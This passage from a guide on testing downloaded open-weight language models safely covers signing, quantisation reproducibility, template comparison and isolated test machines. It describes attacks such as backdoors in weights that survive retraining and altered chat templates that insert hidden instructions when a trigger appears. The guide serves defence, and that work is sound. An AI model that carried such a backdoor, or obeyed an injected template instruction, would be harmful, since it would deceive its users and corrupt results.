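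Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model hubs should adopt this system. Excluding hashing, signing took about half a second and checking a signature took about six milliseconds, so the added time is a weak objection. Another objection is that machine-learning software changes too quickly for a standard to be worthwhile. They reply that the hubs can handle signing, which would avoid building it into every library.

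Studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn's team, found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older system for signing commits. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, but some large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explains how to check the signatures on its Granite models and which certificate or identity to expect, though IBM still calls the feature experimental. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that systems that download and run models still leave users to check the signatures.

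Past experience suggests that optional signing will spread slowly. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. Maintainers who started signing tended to continue. OpenSSF has worked with Google's model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This would remove most of the effort of signing, but if the signature depends only on the uploader's hub account, anyone who takes over the account can also get a valid signature.

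A signature on Meta's weights would not cover someone else's 4-bit copy, because quantisation produces a new file. The person who made the copy could sign it, but their signature would not show that the copy came from Meta's weights. To show that, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings. Only 19 model cards gave the version of llama.cpp.

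Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The model cards did not contain enough information to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. The team had to work out a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, how many bits each part of the model used. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The quantisers had apparently done honest work, but users had no practical way to confirm it. An exact match does not show whether the original weights are safe, however, and any backdoor in them would carry over to the quantised copy.

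Developers also document little about how they trained their models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 7.1% of models named a training dataset in their metadata. Some organisations ask for an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models. Every list had the required structure, but many lacked information about the model's limitations and safety risks. Uploaders supply the information, so even a complete list does not prove what went into a model.

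### Checking the files before loading them

The tester can avoid most hostile code by downloading only the safetensors weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and the template. Safetensors stops pickle attacks but has no effect on other files in the repository. If a model comes only as pickle, the best fallback is to load it in PyTorch's restricted mode on an isolated machine.

The `trust_remote_code` option should stay off, and Transformers needs to be version 5.3.0 or later because earlier versions have the configuration flaw. If the model can't run without its own Python code, the tester should read that code at the pinned commit. Code that defines a model mostly does arithmetic on matrices, and it rarely needs to start other programs, read passwords from environment variables or decode a long block of unreadable text. A careful reader will catch crude attacks but may miss a well-disguised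 one.

Comparing templates takes a few minutes. The tester extracts the template from the GGUF file without loading the model, downloads the developer's template, and lists the lines that differ. A repository or file can contain more than one template, so the tester needs to check each one. Ordinary templates loop over the messages, check who wrote each one and add markers. A condition that looks for particular words in a message is suspicious, and so is an instruction to the model about how to answer. Running a few conversations through both templates is not enough, because the resulting prompts will be identical unless a conversation contains the trigger.

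The tester can avoid judging whether each difference is innocent by running the 4-bit weights with Meta's template, since engines such as llama.cpp and vLLM accept a template from the user. This removes any hidden instruction in the copy's template, but not a backdoor in the weights. Düzgün reports that gguf-radar can also rebuild a file with hidden trailing data as a clean GGUF file without changing the weights.

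A scan is worth running because it is quick and catches known attacks, but scanners miss so much that a clean result is only weak evidence that a file is safe. If a scanner fails to open a file, the tester should treat the file as unchecked.

### The test machine

The first run should be on a machine that the tester can do without. NCSC NZ recommends keeping outside data on dedicated, isolated systems until it passes basic checks, and the same precaution suits models. A virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) is usually the most convenient choice. The tester installs the software, saves a snapshot and restores it after each experiment. A container is easier to set up, but it shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on, and one version of the fake Qwen2 malware could break out of containers.

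The test machine should hold nothing worth stealing, such as personal files, saved browser logins, or keys for other computers, and it should have no write access to shared folders. The Hugging Face token required for gated models such as Llama should also stay off it, so the tester downloads the files on another machine and copies them across without loading them there. Many rented cloud machines give temporary credentials to any program that requests them, so the tester should turn this feature off or give the machine an account with no permissions.

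After copying the files, the tester disconnects the virtual machine from all networks, including the local one. The offline setting in Transformers is not enough because it controls only the library, so hostile code can still use the network. Without a connection, a credential stealer can't send anything out, a reverse shell can't reach its owner, and a script can't fetch its next instructions. The attack through the configuration flaw in Transformers would also have failed, because it had to download its code.

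The software should run under an account without administrator rights, with read-only access to the model files. If the test involves an agent, its tools need limits too. An agent that handles email can use a fake inbox and a send function that only writes to a log. It shouldn't have PowerShell or another command line unless the experiment is about commands. If someone had run timdedid's model this way, it would have had no way to carry out the hidden instruction. After the test, the tester can copy the results out as plain text.

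Isolation has limits even against hostile code. A flaw in the virtual machine software or graphics driver could let the code escape, and it can stay inactive until a certain date or until it has a network connection. A first run without visible problems is therefore not a good reason to move the model to an everyday computer.

### Why isolation does not make the answers trustworthy

Isolation restricts what a program can reach, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the model's answers and acting on them on another machine. Mir2k's models printed a command for the user to run. The command would have done limited damage on a disconnected test machine, but it would have started the malware if the user had pasted it into an ordinary computer that also held the model file.

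Isolating the machine from the network doesn't prevent wrong answers either. Fogel's altered template would have made models just as inaccurate on an isolated machine. In the secret-key test, a hidden instruction could make the model reveal the key more easily, and the tester would then publish the altered copy's leak rate as Llama's.

The model's answers need separate checks. The tester can send the same prompts to the copy and to the developer's original and look into any large differences, though this can miss a backdoor. Someone should review code the model writes before using it, and check the model's factual claims against another source.

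### Threats against precautions

In the table below, "stopped" means the precaution blocks the attack if the tester applies it correctly, the software is up to date, and nobody has stolen the developer's signing account. "Reduced" means the attack becomes less likely or does less harm.

| Precaution | Pickle code | Repository code | Altered template | Weight backdoor | Impersonation | Mislabelled data |
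|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the developer's own link | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Pin a reviewed commit and check hashes | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected |
| Check the developer's signature on all files | Reduced | Reduced | Stopped | Reduced | Stopped | Unaffected |
| Load only safetensors | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
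| Leave repository code off | Unaffected | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Read repository code before running it | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Use the developer's template | Unaffected | Unaffected | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Scan the files | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected |
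| Run on an isolated machine | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected |
| Check a sample of labels by hand | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced |

Pinning and hashing help against most threats only by preventing later changes. A signature protects against an altered template only if the tester runs the signed files, so it doesn't help with someone else's quantised copy. Isolation reduces the harm from altered templates and weight backdoors when they make the model produce commands, but not when they make it produce wrong answers.

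None of these precautions stops a weight backdoor. Published training data helps little, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?*, partly because users can't verify that the developer trained the model on that data. NCSC NZ suggests that fine-tuning a model or pruning some of its weights can disrupt malware stored in the weights, often with some loss of performance. This is a reasonable defence against such malware, but Anthropic's experiments showed that trained backdoors can survive further training. For important uses, the practical response is to limit what the model can do and have people check its output.

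### How much effort is reasonable?

NCSC NZ's guidance is for organisations and lets each one decide which measures matter most for its risks. A student experimenting at home mainly risks personal passwords and files. A research group also risks publishing wrong results, and one bad download may spread to every member. A company may let customers use the model or connect it to internal systems.

| Task | Student | Research group | Company |
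|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Use the developer's repository | Keep a shared list of checked models | Keep a register of approved versions and block other downloads |
| Fixing the version | Write down the commit | Store one copy with its hashes | Check hashes or signatures automatically each time a model starts |
| Repository code | Avoid models that need it | Have a second person read it | Require a security review |
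| Templates | Use the developer's | Compare and save the differences | Compare automatically and block unexplained changes |
| Test machine | A virtual machine with the network off | A clean image that members copy for each test | A separate, monitored network |
| If something goes wrong | Erase the machine and replace passwords | Tell other users of the copy and recheck results | Follow a plan that staff have rehearsed |

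The student's precautions are mostly free and take an afternoon to set up. A group can save work by having one person download and check each model and everyone else load the stored copy. This also makes it easier to report the exact version in a paper.

Several items in the company column come from the joint guidance, which recommends a register of tested and approved model versions, a bill of materials, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and a response plan for supply-chain incidents. It also recommends testing each new version before approving it, which includes updates from trusted developers.

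Companies can buy some of these precautions from a cloud provider. Hugging Face's integration with Microsoft Azure requires safetensors, restricts `trust_remote_code` and scans models before a customer can import them, according to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026). These measures address hostile code, so the customer still has to test how the model behaves.

Companies that run their own servers may have to build the checks themselves. Kliukovkin has proposed adding them to KServe, a widely used system for serving models, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026. KServe would compare each download with an expected hash or signature and refuse to start the model if they did not match. It would check the files only once, so another program with access to the same storage could change them afterwards.
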